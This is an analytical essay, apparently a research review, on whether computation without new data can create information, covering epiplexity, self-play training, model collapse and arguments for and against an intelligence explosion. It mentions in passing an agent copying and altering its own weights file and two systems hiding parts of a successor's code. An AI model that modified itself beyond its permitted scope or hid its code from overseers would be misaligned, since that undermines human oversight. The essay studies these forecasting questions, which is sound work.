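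### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues designed epiplexity for this purpose. They start from what they call a paradox. Claude Shannon's information theory and algorithmic information theory both imply that deterministic processing can add only small amounts of information. The non-growth rule is one version of this. Another is the data processing inequality, under which processing data can't increase the information it contains about its source. Yet mathematicians derive new theorems from old axioms, and AlphaZero learned openings and strategy from the rules. Finzi and colleagues resolve the paradox by limiting the observer's computing time.

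Let X be a random body of data, such as a training set. Consider all programs P that can, within T steps, generate samples and also compute the probability of any given outcome. Among these, choose the program that minimises

|P| + expected value of −log P(X)

The first term is the length of the program, and the second is the length of the data when encoded with that program. Their values for the chosen program are the epiplexity of X, S_T(X), and its time-bounded entropy, H_T(X). Epiplexity is meant to capture the structure that an observer with T steps can learn, and time-bounded entropy is meant to capture what still looks random to that observer.

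For example, suppose the task is to predict a million bits of a simulation's results from its known starting states, and only three programs are worth considering.

| Program | Its length in bits | Bits still needed for the results | Total | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every bit even odds | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 | 2^20 |
| Knows which patterns usually form | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 | 2^35 |
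| Runs the simulation exactly | 500 | 0 | 500 | 2^60 |

An observer limited to 2^40 steps does best with the second program, so the epiplexity is 20,000 bits and the time-bounded entropy is 600,000 bits. An observer limited to 2^60 steps does best with the third program, and the figures fall to 500 and 0. The data are the same in both cases, but the observer with less time has more to learn because it can't finish running the shorter third program within its limit.

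The paper's theorems mostly concern randomness. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from coin flips. For an observer limited to polynomial time (the number of steps may grow only as a fixed power of the length), the long string has nearly the maximum entropy and almost no epiplexity. Stretching 256 bits to a million would add close to a million bits of time-bounded entropy, although Kt, like K, stays small. The result assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.

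The paper's theorem about structure is much weaker. Under a similar assumption, the epiplexity of some data grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of their length, which Finzi and colleagues call very modest. The proof also relies on a program with a secret key much longer than the epiplexity the theorem guarantees, so it doesn't show that a short program can produce a lot of structure. They think there is probably no general limit on how far the epiplexity of data can exceed the length of the program that generated them, but this is a conjecture. Their case that computation can create structure depends on their experiments.

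### Estimating epiplexity from training curves

Nobody can search through all programs for the best one, so the experiments use neural networks. Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from how a network's loss, the number of bits it needs for each new token, falls during training. The network needs more bits for a token when it first sees it than it would need once trained. Adding up these differences gives the estimate, which is the area under the loss curve and above its final level. Counting the network's stored weights instead would overstate what it has learned, particularly for a large network trained on little data.

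If the loss falls in a straight line from 8 bits per token to 3 over ten million tokens and then stays there, the estimate is 25 million bits. On coin flips the loss never falls, so the estimate is zero. On a very simple pattern the loss falls almost at once, so the estimate is also small.

This method is easy to apply to any training run but isn't rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another, and the difference need not be an upper bound. A second method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and counts the bits needed to specify each sample to someone who already has the student. This gives a complete description of the finished student. The second method usually takes between two and ten times as long as the first, and its estimates are typically several times smaller, though the two methods mostly rank datasets in the same order. Both methods require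 trying many network sizes and lengths of training, and keeping the combination with the smallest total description for each computing budget.

### Three programs of the same length

The main experiment on creating information by computation uses elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells with values of 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are eight possible neighbourhoods, so eight bits specify the rule. Finzi and colleagues took rows of 64 cells, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained networks of various sizes to predict the final row from the first. Their estimates are for 100 million predicted cells.

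With rule 15, the networks quickly learned to predict perfectly, so epiplexity and entropy were low. With rule 30, they made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was zero. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly as the networks were given more compute, and epiplexity was high. The three generating programs have the same length and running time, so neither K nor the amount of computation used to generate the data explains the difference.

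But these estimates don't match the definition of epiplexity. An ordinary computer can calculate all 100 million final cells exactly in minutes, using 4.8 billion cell updates, which is far less work than training the networks. A short program that applies the rule 48 times would therefore fit within the time limit. By the definition, that program would bring the entropy down to about zero and the epiplexity to a few hundred bits for all three rules. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that using one type of network instead of all programs introduces an error, which they expect to be small in most cases, but here it accounts for the entire result. The experiment measures how much this kind of network can learn when it has to give the answer directly.

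Another of their experiments, which ran the cellular automaton rule 54 for 64 steps, shows the same thing. Some networks had to output every fourth row up to the last, and others only the last row. With little computing, the first group did worse. Above a certain compute budget, their total description length and epiplexity suddenly dropped, probably because they had learned the short rule and were applying it repeatedly. Networks that output rows 8, 16 or 32 steps apart had no such advantage. Those that output only the last row had to learn more and more about the patterns that rule 54 produces. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the idea to simulated markets, similarly notes that the epiplexity of simulated data can collapse if the learner gets the simulator's code.

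Epiplexity is thus high when the observer can't use the short explanation. For cellular automata, the only obstacle was how the networks had to answer. For chess, no computer can use the short explanation, since none can run minimax to the end of the game. According to Finzi and colleagues, the tens of millions of parameters in AlphaZero's network hold shortcuts that it learned in training and that a player with unlimited time wouldn't need. This explanation is plausible, but they don't estimate how much epiplexity the games contained.

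A learner can also acquire a method that the program generating its data never used. In one experiment, a short program made a random table of the probabilities that each of eight symbols follows another, and used it to generate sequences of 512 symbols. The network received the sequence and part of the table, and learned to use the visible part and estimate the hidden part from the symbols so far. The program had the full table, so it never had to estimate anything. Epiplexity was highest when the program hid some but not all of the table, because the network then had to learn both methods.

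### Whether more structure means more ability

Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee that what a network learned is useful. Their best test used games from the chess site Lichess. Some networks were trained on each game's moves followed by the final position, and others on the final position followed by the moves. The second order is harder to predict because the network has to work back from the position to the moves, and its estimated epiplexity was higher. After further training on 50,000 examples, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the networks trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Rearranging the data is a trivial computation, so this is a small gain in ability without any new data.

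*Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) looked for the same connection in text. It trained a separate model with 124 million parameters on each of five sources, such as Wikipedia and GitHub, and tested the models on seven tasks. The sources with higher epiplexity tended to produce better models, with a correlation of 0.88. With only five sources, however, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about one time in twenty. Some sources may also have produced better models because their subject matter was closer to that of the tests.

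### What self-play systems start with

AlphaZero is the standard example of a system that improved without outside data. Its designers supplied a learning algorithm, an untrained network and the rules of the game, including what counts as a win. After thousands of hours on specialised processors, it played at a superhuman level. It wasn't strictly a closed system, because its training involved random choices, but these contained no information about good play, and a pseudorandom generator would probably have worked as well. So computation alone can greatly improve a system's ability when thinking time is limited.

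Later systems based on language models provide less clear evidence. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has a model set itself programming tasks and then solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, with one of the three missing for the model to supply. Ordinary software runs each proposed program to check that it works and always gives the same output, and to determine that output.

The executor lets the model set itself tasks that it can't yet solve. Running a program can be easy even when finding an input that produces a given output is hard, as with Mahoney's product of two primes. The model can propose a program and an input, let the executor compute the output, and then try to recover an input from the output alone. In 2008 Mahoney was looking for tests of this kind, which are hard to pass but easy to mark.

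However, the model in *Absolute Zero* had already learned from a large amount of text before self-play began. The "zero" refers only to the data for the later training. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) describes a general scheme that covers this system and R-Zero, a similar one that looks for problems its solver is unsure about and uses its own answers. In this scheme, the model that sets the problems and the one that solves them start as copies of the same pretrained model. If such a system improves, it may have worked out something new or become better at using what it had already read, and we can't tell which from its scores alone.

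Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, point out that self-play systems make progress but often stall after a few rounds. In *Absolute Zero*, the model tended to propose trivial tasks, such as programs that return their input unchanged. R-Zero and a later system peaked early and then got worse. Liu and colleagues explain this using epiplexity. A task teaches the model something only if it contains structure that the model hasn't learned yet but can learn with the computing it has. As the solver improves, the problem-setter has to keep producing such tasks, and the model may need to grow or spend longer on each problem.

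They also argue that self-play without new data is fundamentally limited because the pretrained weights contain a finite amount of information. This is true of Shannon information, but it doesn't establish where the limit lies. AlphaZero reached superhuman play from the rules of chess, which contain a few hundred bytes. A problem-setter that drifts towards trivial tasks seems to have a poor training signal rather than to have run out of information. Outside documents may still be the easiest remedy in practice, since they are a ready source of new kinds of problems.

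### Self-play from random weights

A cleaner test would start from untrained networks and measure skills that no set of game rules defines. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) did this in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, using two randomly initialised networks, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs in a tiny universal programming language, a simple machine runs them, and the learner trains only on predicting their output byte by byte. The researchers test how well the learner predicts real text, images, speech, melodies and DNA, none of which either network trained on.

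The generator needs a reward for writing useful programs. The reward compares the direction in which a program's output would push the learner's weights with the direction in which those weights have moved over the latter half of training so far. A program scores highly if the learner still has much to learn from its output and that learning continues what it has already learned. Output that the learner has mastered hardly pushes the weights, and noise should push them in unrelated directions. Rewarding output for being hard to predict would fail, because adding random bytes makes any output harder to predict without making it more instructive.

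On most of the datasets, the learner's loss fell predictably as the two networks used more computing. The trend fits a curve of the form

L = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss in bits per byte, C is the computing used, and E, A and α are constants fitted separately for each dataset. The curves were broadly similar across the different kinds of data, except for DNA, and the exponents α were comparable to those from training directly on natural data. This means that the loss fell towards its floor at a similar rate, not that the learner predicted English as well as a network trained on English. The learner also picked up tasks from examples in its input without further training, and the generator came across known mathematical sequences.

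For comparison, Cowsik and colleagues trained networks on programs drawn at random from the same language, with shorter programs more likely, much as in Solomonoff's mixture. The loss fell substantially more slowly. Both versions covered every computable pattern and gave short programs more weight, so most of the advantage must come from choosing programs to suit what the learner could learn next. Networks trained on artificial grammars did well on language-like data but less consistently on other data.

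Natural data entered the experiment in one place, when Cowsik and colleagues used the loss on samples of web text and DNA to choose the learning rates, the batch size and one other setting. If each of the four settings had ten possible values, the choice would convey about 13 bits, far too little to contain any knowledge of English. It could still have selected a version of the method that happens to suit such data. The researchers also chose the reward after trying several at small scale. The machine supplies random bits to the programs, so this too isn't strictly a closed system, though random bits contain no information about text or images.

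The learner probably benefits because copying, nesting and repetition are common both in the output of programs and in text, music and images. The no-free-lunch theorem rules out such a benefit if all possible data are equally likely, so the method works only because natural data share these patterns. The designers built in the assumption that they do when they chose to generate data with programs, and someone who holds that computation creates nothing could point to that choice. However, the assumption takes few bits to state, and acting on it took a great deal of computing.

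### What computation can't replace

Computation alone can make a system much more capable if the measure of capability takes computing time into account, as AlphaZero demonstrates for games with known rules. The theorems about Kolmogorov complexity (K) don't conflict with this because they allow unlimited computing time. Proofs and programs whose results a computer can check are the next most favourable case, because a system can generate its own reliable feedback. The language-model experiments are consistent with large gains from computation alone in these areas, but they can't establish such gains because the models start from human text.

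Facts about the world still have to come from outside, like the ten hidden coin flips. Cowsik and colleagues' learner could not discover the name of a particular river through any amount of self-play, and text is full of such names. These missing facts contribute to E, the loss in their formula that would remain however much computing the two networks used. E also includes the loss from whatever even a reader who knew all the relevant facts could not predict. Subtracting the lowest loss achievable by training on natural text from E would therefore estimate how much of that text's predictability has to come from outside. For now, E is extrapolated from runs of at most about 34 billion tokens, and such estimates can change considerably when longer runs become available.

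## What the debate implies for forecasts of self-improving systems

More computing can help a system draw new conclusions from what it already knows, but it can't supply missing facts, such as the results of the ten hidden coin flips. Several arguments that self-improving systems must stall assume a shortage of facts, so they apply to a forecast only if the systems it covers have that shortage.

Zenil and colleagues give an example of a learner whose data contains the answer but who hasn't found it yet. A list has *n* positions, and one, chosen at random, holds a 1 while the rest hold 0. If *n* is 1,024, the list contains the 10 bits needed to specify the position of the 1. A learner with time to inspect only half the positions finds the 1 half the time. Otherwise it gains 1 bit by narrowing the search to the other 512, so its average gain is 5.5 bits. With more time it gets all 10 bits without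 new data, while a learner without the list gains none however long it computes.

The data processing inequality sets an upper limit of 10 bits with the list and 0 bits without it. It doesn't determine how close a particular method gets to that limit in the time available.

### How high the ceiling is

For a closed system, the non-growth rule sets a similar ceiling on the algorithmic complexity of any successor. This ceiling can be high for a trained model, since a trillion 8-bit parameters can hold up to 8 × 10^12 bits, or one terabyte, before the system takes in any new data. That is 8,000 times Mahoney's estimate of what a human brain can learn. A ceiling that high would rule out only successors whose shortest description is longer than a terabyte.

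The ceiling on a given model's complexity may be lower, because its weights can also be reproduced from its training code, its training data and the random choices made in training. If those compress to 2 × 10^12 bits, the complexity of the weights can't be much above that, however many parameters the model has.

Observations raise the ceiling on a system's algorithmic complexity. A system that stores a gigabyte of incompressible sensor readings a day adds 8 × 10^9 bits daily, and would double a ceiling of 8 × 10^12 bits in 1,000 days. A gigabyte of radio static raises the ceiling just as much, so for a forecast it matters more whether the readings are relevant to what the system needs to know.

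### Models trained on their own output

Zenil and colleagues also have an argument that doesn't depend on the size of the system. Suppose a model with distribution Q generates text, and a successor R trains only to predict that text. The successor's expected loss is

expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) is the entropy of the old model's output, which the successor can't change. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D is zero only if R equals Q, so the best possible successor is an exact copy of the old model.

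For example, suppose a model gives heads a probability of 60% for a fair coin, and its successor is trained on its output. On that output, a copy of the model would have an average loss of 0.971 bits per toss, while a successor with the correct odds would have a loss of 1 bit, so training would push the successor away from the correct odds.

In practice, the successor sees only a limited number of samples, which makes things worse. Zenil and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each generation's probabilities are just the frequencies in N samples from the generation before. The chance that two random draws differ, which measures diversity, is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 samples, it halves in about 69 generations. Rare outcomes are especially likely to disappear. An outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of not appearing among 100 samples. Once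 an outcome is missing it can't return, so eventually only one is left.

Researchers call this kind of degeneration model collapse. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats it as a general obstacle to self-improvement, citing a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that even a tiny share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. Zenil and colleagues conclude from the same literature that collapse can occur when each generation's output replaces the earlier data, but that keeping the earlier data and adding the new output can prevent it, as can correcting the output before training on it. Their reading seems better because distinguishing these ways of training makes the published results consistent.

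Zenil and colleagues also correct two claims in the argument as too strong. The first was that every generation needs at least some fixed share of real data. Suppose each new model is a mixture of the real distribution and the previous model. If the real share shrinks towards zero as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 generations, and the error keeps falling towards zero because the sum of the shares grows without limit. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum stays below 0.65, and about half the error remains for ever. The second claim was that a preference for short programs escapes the limits on information. They now say only that such a preference may help a learner to find what its data already contain.

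One experiment compared three learners on 48 hidden rules. Each learner started with eight bits of a sequence and made 14 updates. The first ran in a closed loop, accepting its own prediction as the next bit each time. It ended with 54% of the continuation right, about the same as at the start, and found the hidden rule in one case out of 48. The second received the true value of a randomly chosen bit at each update and got 99% right. The third asked for the bit on which its leading hypotheses disagreed most and got 100% right. All three fit the data they had accepted perfectly, so that fit didn't show whether they were improving.

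The result is less general than it looks because the helpful answers were facts. The benchmark contained 11,250 possible rules, and eight bits can sort these into at most 256 groups, so no closed learner could have identified the rules reliably, however well it used its data.

### A judge inside the loop

A closed loop can improve if it does more than imitate. Suppose a model generates answers, a filter discards some, and a successor learns to copy the rest. If 20% of the model's answers are right, and the filter passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, then 18% of all answers are right and pass, while 24% are wrong and pass, so the successor gets 43% right. Each further round triples the odds of a right answer, which raises the share to 69% and then 87%.

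This fails if the filter shares the model's blind spots. Suppose two in ten of the model's answers are right at first, and one in ten is wrong in a way that the filter misses, so the filter passes these wrong answers as readily as right ones. Filtering never changes the ratio between these two groups, so the model can't get beyond two thirds right. At that point the filter passes 90% of the model's answers, the same share as if they were all right.

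Such blind spots seem more likely when the model and the filter have the same origin. When Zenil and colleagues tested language models as digit predictors, models from the same family departed from the reference class in more similar ways than models from different families did (a correlation of 0.47 against 0.29). The researchers chose this comparison after another had shown no difference, and they call the finding exploratory.

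Game rules, proof checkers and speed tests avoid the problem. Zenil and colleagues call loops that use them "open", meaning that the model's own distribution doesn't determine the test's result. The test can still be part of a closed system as the complexity theorems define one, as the rules of chess were for AlphaZero. Their argument therefore supports the claim that improvement needs a standard that doesn't drift along with the model, but not the stronger claim that a system cut off from the world can't improve. Such a standard is hard to arrange in open-ended research, where the system would also have to improve its own tests. Zenil and colleagues say that a system trained only to match its own output would count against their argument if it kept making discoveries that outsiders could verify.

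### Designers that know their designs

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) argues against an intelligence explosion using a measure of intelligence that doesn't use description length. Agents rate higher the further they can count beyond the finite numbers. The count goes past 0, 1, 2 and so on to ω, the first infinite ordinal, then to ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually to ω·2, ω² and much larger ordinals.

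A program can stand for an ordinal. A program that prints nothing stands for 0, and one that prints other such programs stands for the smallest ordinal above all of theirs. A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on for ever stands for ω. Writing programs for larger and larger ordinals repeatedly takes new ideas, which is why Alexander considers ordinals a reasonable test of intelligence. He imagines an agent in an empty room that spends eternity listing what it knows. He defines its intelligence as the smallest ordinal above every ordinal whose program it knows to be valid.

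Suppose agent A knows agent B's code and knows that B never asserts a falsehood. A can write a program that prints every program B will ever declare valid. Since A knows that B is right about all of them, A knows that the new program is valid. The new program stands for an ordinal above every ordinal B knows, so A ranks higher than B. Alexander applies this to machines that design machines. A designer presumably knows the code of the machine it builds and makes sure that the machine asserts no false mathematics. On those assumptions, the machine must be less intelligent than its designer.

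The measure ignores speed. A successor that does in a minute what its designer does in a century gets the same rating if both would know the same things given unlimited time. The proof also requires the designer to know that its successor is truthful, which is a very demanding assumption. A designer that tests its successor on a million problems and finds no mistakes has good evidence but not that knowledge, so the theorem doesn't prevent that successor from ranking higher.

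Even someone who rejects the measure has to accept the corollary that agents with a minimal knowledge of ordinals can't form an endless series in which each knows the code and the truthfulness of the next, because ordinals can't decrease for ever. But such a series can have any finite length, so the corollary doesn't set a generation at which the process has to stop. From ω, for example, the next step down could be to a billion, which leaves a billion more steps.

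Alexander claims only that an intelligence explosion is not a foregone conclusion. He also describes an exception, in which two systems each write part of a third and keep their own part secret. Neither knows the whole code, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. If a successor learns from the world after its creation, he suggests telling the designer everything the successor has observed. The comparison then still holds at a particular moment, but a designer without those observations may fall behind.

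### Prediction without new data

*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) relies more directly on the shortage of facts. It starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formula, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort to improve it divided by the system's resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is roughly linear and there is no intelligence explosion.

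Benthall then considers how much resistance an agent meets when it tries to predict better. His agent starts with a prior over hypotheses and adjusts each one's probability by Bayes' rule, according to how well it fits the data. Such an agent has four ways to improve:

- It can calculate the adjustment more accurately, until the calculation is exact.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
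- It could start from better priors, but it has no basis for choosing them apart from data.
- It can get better data, which has no upper limit but requires contact with the world.

He concludes that an agent can't set off an intelligence explosion by rewriting its own algorithms, and that people who worry about AI should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

Benthall's list is useful, but the existence of a limit doesn't show that it is near. Exact Bayesian calculation over a rich set of hypotheses is far beyond any computer, so a real agent might improve its approximations for a long time. On Benthall's list, AlphaZero's rise from beginner to superhuman chess player counts as better calculation, since it received no outside data about chess. Benthall says his argument is not decisive. It doesn't settle the case of an agent that acquires more hardware and data, where whether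 resistance to improvement rises fast enough to prevent an explosion depends on how hard they are to acquire. He gives reasons why this might get harder, such as new sources becoming more difficult to find, but no measurements.

### Von Neumann's threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann wondered why machines make things simpler than themselves, while living organisms reproduce and evolve into more complicated ones. He suggested that machines below a critical size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build machines at least as complicated as themselves. By complication he meant "the potentiality to do things", not how intricate a machine is, so his idea is closer to optimisation power than to algorithmic complexity.

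Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine has a constructor that builds whatever a tape describes, a copier that duplicates tapes, a controller, and a tape describing all three. The controller has the copier duplicate the tape, then has the constructor build a new machine from one copy and attaches the other copy to it. Because the machine uses the tape both as instructions and as something to copy, the tape doesn't need to contain a description of itself. If the tape also describes an extra part, random changes to the section describing it pass to the offspring, and natural selection can act on them.

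This is consistent with the non-growth rule, because copying adds almost no algorithmic complexity and the random changes come from outside the machine. If a program only needs to reproduce itself to reach the threshold, then the threshold for programs is very low, since a program that prints its own source code fits on one line of Python.

Zhang and colleagues propose a comparable threshold for AI systems based on introspection, meaning a system's ability to simulate its own operation. They rely on Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that a program can obtain and use its own source code. Their program simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result and outputs a modified version of itself. They conjecture that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this kind of structure.

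Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem in support, but it applies to self-contained programs that can deliberately turn themselves into any other program. Such a program must contain a description from which it can rebuild itself completely. A program can improve without that much freedom. They also point out that a large model's weights are far bigger than the text it can take in at once. But an agent with access to the file could copy it, alter the copy and measure how well the copy performs, without reading the weights. They acknowledge that their theorems don't guarantee rising performance, and that recursion theory alone doesn't show that today's language models are below the threshold.

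The experiments they review are more useful to a forecaster. Models that revise their own answers tend to stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback they often get worse. The more ambitious Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) rewrites the code that surrounds a language model, keeps an archive of the agents it produces, and judges them by benchmark results. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial, but it doesn't require such a proof. A related system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, lets the evaluators evolve along with the agents, in limited stages.

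Zhang and colleagues see the dependence on benchmarks and human criteria as a sign that these systems are not yet autonomous. That description is fair, but one would expect the same dependence in any loop that works, because a benchmark supplies a standard that the agent's own opinion doesn't affect. The greater weakness is that improvement on a coding benchmark may not make the system better at finding the next improvement. Zhang and colleagues classify nearly all current systems as improving at tasks by a fixed method.

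### Returns on research effort

The arguments so far don't show how fast a self-improving system would improve. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) thinks the rate depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a system improves when it uses its gains to improve itself further.

He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, though he doesn't claim that intelligence would behave like uranium. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction doubled every two minutes. With an average below 1, it would have levelled off. The same arithmetic applies to improvements. If each one leads to another half as large, an initial gain of one unit adds up to 2 units. If each leads to another nine tenths as large, the total is 10. If each leads to a larger one, the total grows without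 limit until something changes the ratio.

The time between rounds also matters. A small share of the reactor's neutrons arrived late, and without them each fission would have caused an average of 0.9946 further fissions. Had the immediate neutrons alone brought that average to 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI system that can improve its own software within hours would improve much faster than one that must wait for a new chip factory, even if the gain per round is the same.

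Yudkowsky describes three possibilities. In a "fizzle", results grow only with the logarithm of the effort. A million units of work then give about 19.93 units of improvement, and reinvesting these adds only 0.00003 units more. In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, and no single system contributes more than a small part of the progress. In an "explosion", one system reinvests its gains so quickly that it leaves everyone else behind.

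He cites human evolution in support of the explosion case, since later advances in intelligence didn't take ten times as long as earlier ones. He admits that this is greatly oversimplified, and adds that people have never been able to use their discoveries to speed up their neurons or enlarge their brains, whereas an AI system could make the equivalent changes. This is a good reason not to assume that AI progress will follow the past growth of the economy, but it doesn't establish how large the returns would be. None of the three cases involves algorithmic complexity. They depend on how hard each improvement is to find, and even a short improvement can take a very long search.

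### Whether the feedback sustains itself

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow even if AI does all the research. The paper models algorithmic efficiency, which rises as an AI system needs less computing to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

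They define self-sustaining acceleration as growth that speeds up even when the number of researchers and the amount of computing stay the same. In their basic model of AI research, the condition is

a + b × c > 1

- *a* is the percentage change in the pace of discovery when algorithms are already 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from AI.
- *b* is the percentage change in the pace of discovery when AI is 1% more capable.
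- *c* is the percentage change in AI capability when algorithms are 1% more efficient.

Pace means the absolute amount of new efficiency per year. In the industries economists have studied, from farming to semiconductors, *a* is well below 1, so steady percentage growth has needed ever more researchers. If *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.8 and *c* is 0.5, then *a* + *bc* is 0.8, and doubling efficiency multiplies the pace of discovery by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Because the pace hasn't doubled, percentage growth slows. If *b* is 1.4 instead, the sum is 1.1, doubling efficiency multiplies the pace by 2.14, and percentage growth accelerates.

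These values can change over time. If AI becomes very good at writing code but still needs people to choose promising research directions, further gains in coding will help less and less, and *b* will fall. Shortages of data or processors can have similar effects, so a period of acceleration might be brief. In an extended version of the model, economic growth pays for more processors and data, which could relieve the shortages.

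An experiment's result can resemble both a conclusion and a fact from outside the system. The code, the data and the random choices determine how well a new training method will work, so a closed system could in principle deduce the result. But often nobody knows a way to find out that takes less computation than training the model. For a research group, the result is then effectively a fact from outside, which the group can get only as fast as the available hardware allows.

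Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimated how strong the feedback is now. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability, makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a figure of about 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, gains of 9% per point would multiply productivity by 2.4, while gains of 15% would multiply it by 4.

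On these figures, AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues stress that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and they see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising, so it is a poor basis for ruling out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. For a better estimate, they want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

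AI's share of the research work would need careful interpretation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that recursive improvement can take place in a whole research organisation, made up of people, AI agents, automated tests and computers, and that a larger role for AI doesn't by itself demonstrate a sustained loop. Suppose AI's share rises from 10% to 50% while models keep improving at the same rate. The AI might be replacing people without adding much, or it might be making up for discoveries that are getting harder. To tell which, one would have to know how fast progress would have been without it.

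Research organisations of this kind collect data, run tests and buy hardware, so they aren't closed systems, and the limit that the non-growth rule sets on their models keeps rising. The arguments of Mahoney and Troynikov therefore have little bearing on when their progress will slow. The time and money needed to get answers from outside matter much more, and a capable system can reduce both by asking better questions. In Zenil and colleagues' experiment, the learner that chose its own questions needed an average of 5.0 updates to find the hidden rule, about 30% fewer than the 7.3 needed by the one that received random answers, with each failure counted as 15. But five rounds would still take ten years if each answer required a two-year clinical trial, compared with about five hours if each required an hour of computing.

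Faster AI research might therefore not bring equally fast progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. A system could become much better at problems that can be scored quickly and automatically, and so speed up AI research, while work that depends on slow experiments or scarce data advances much less.
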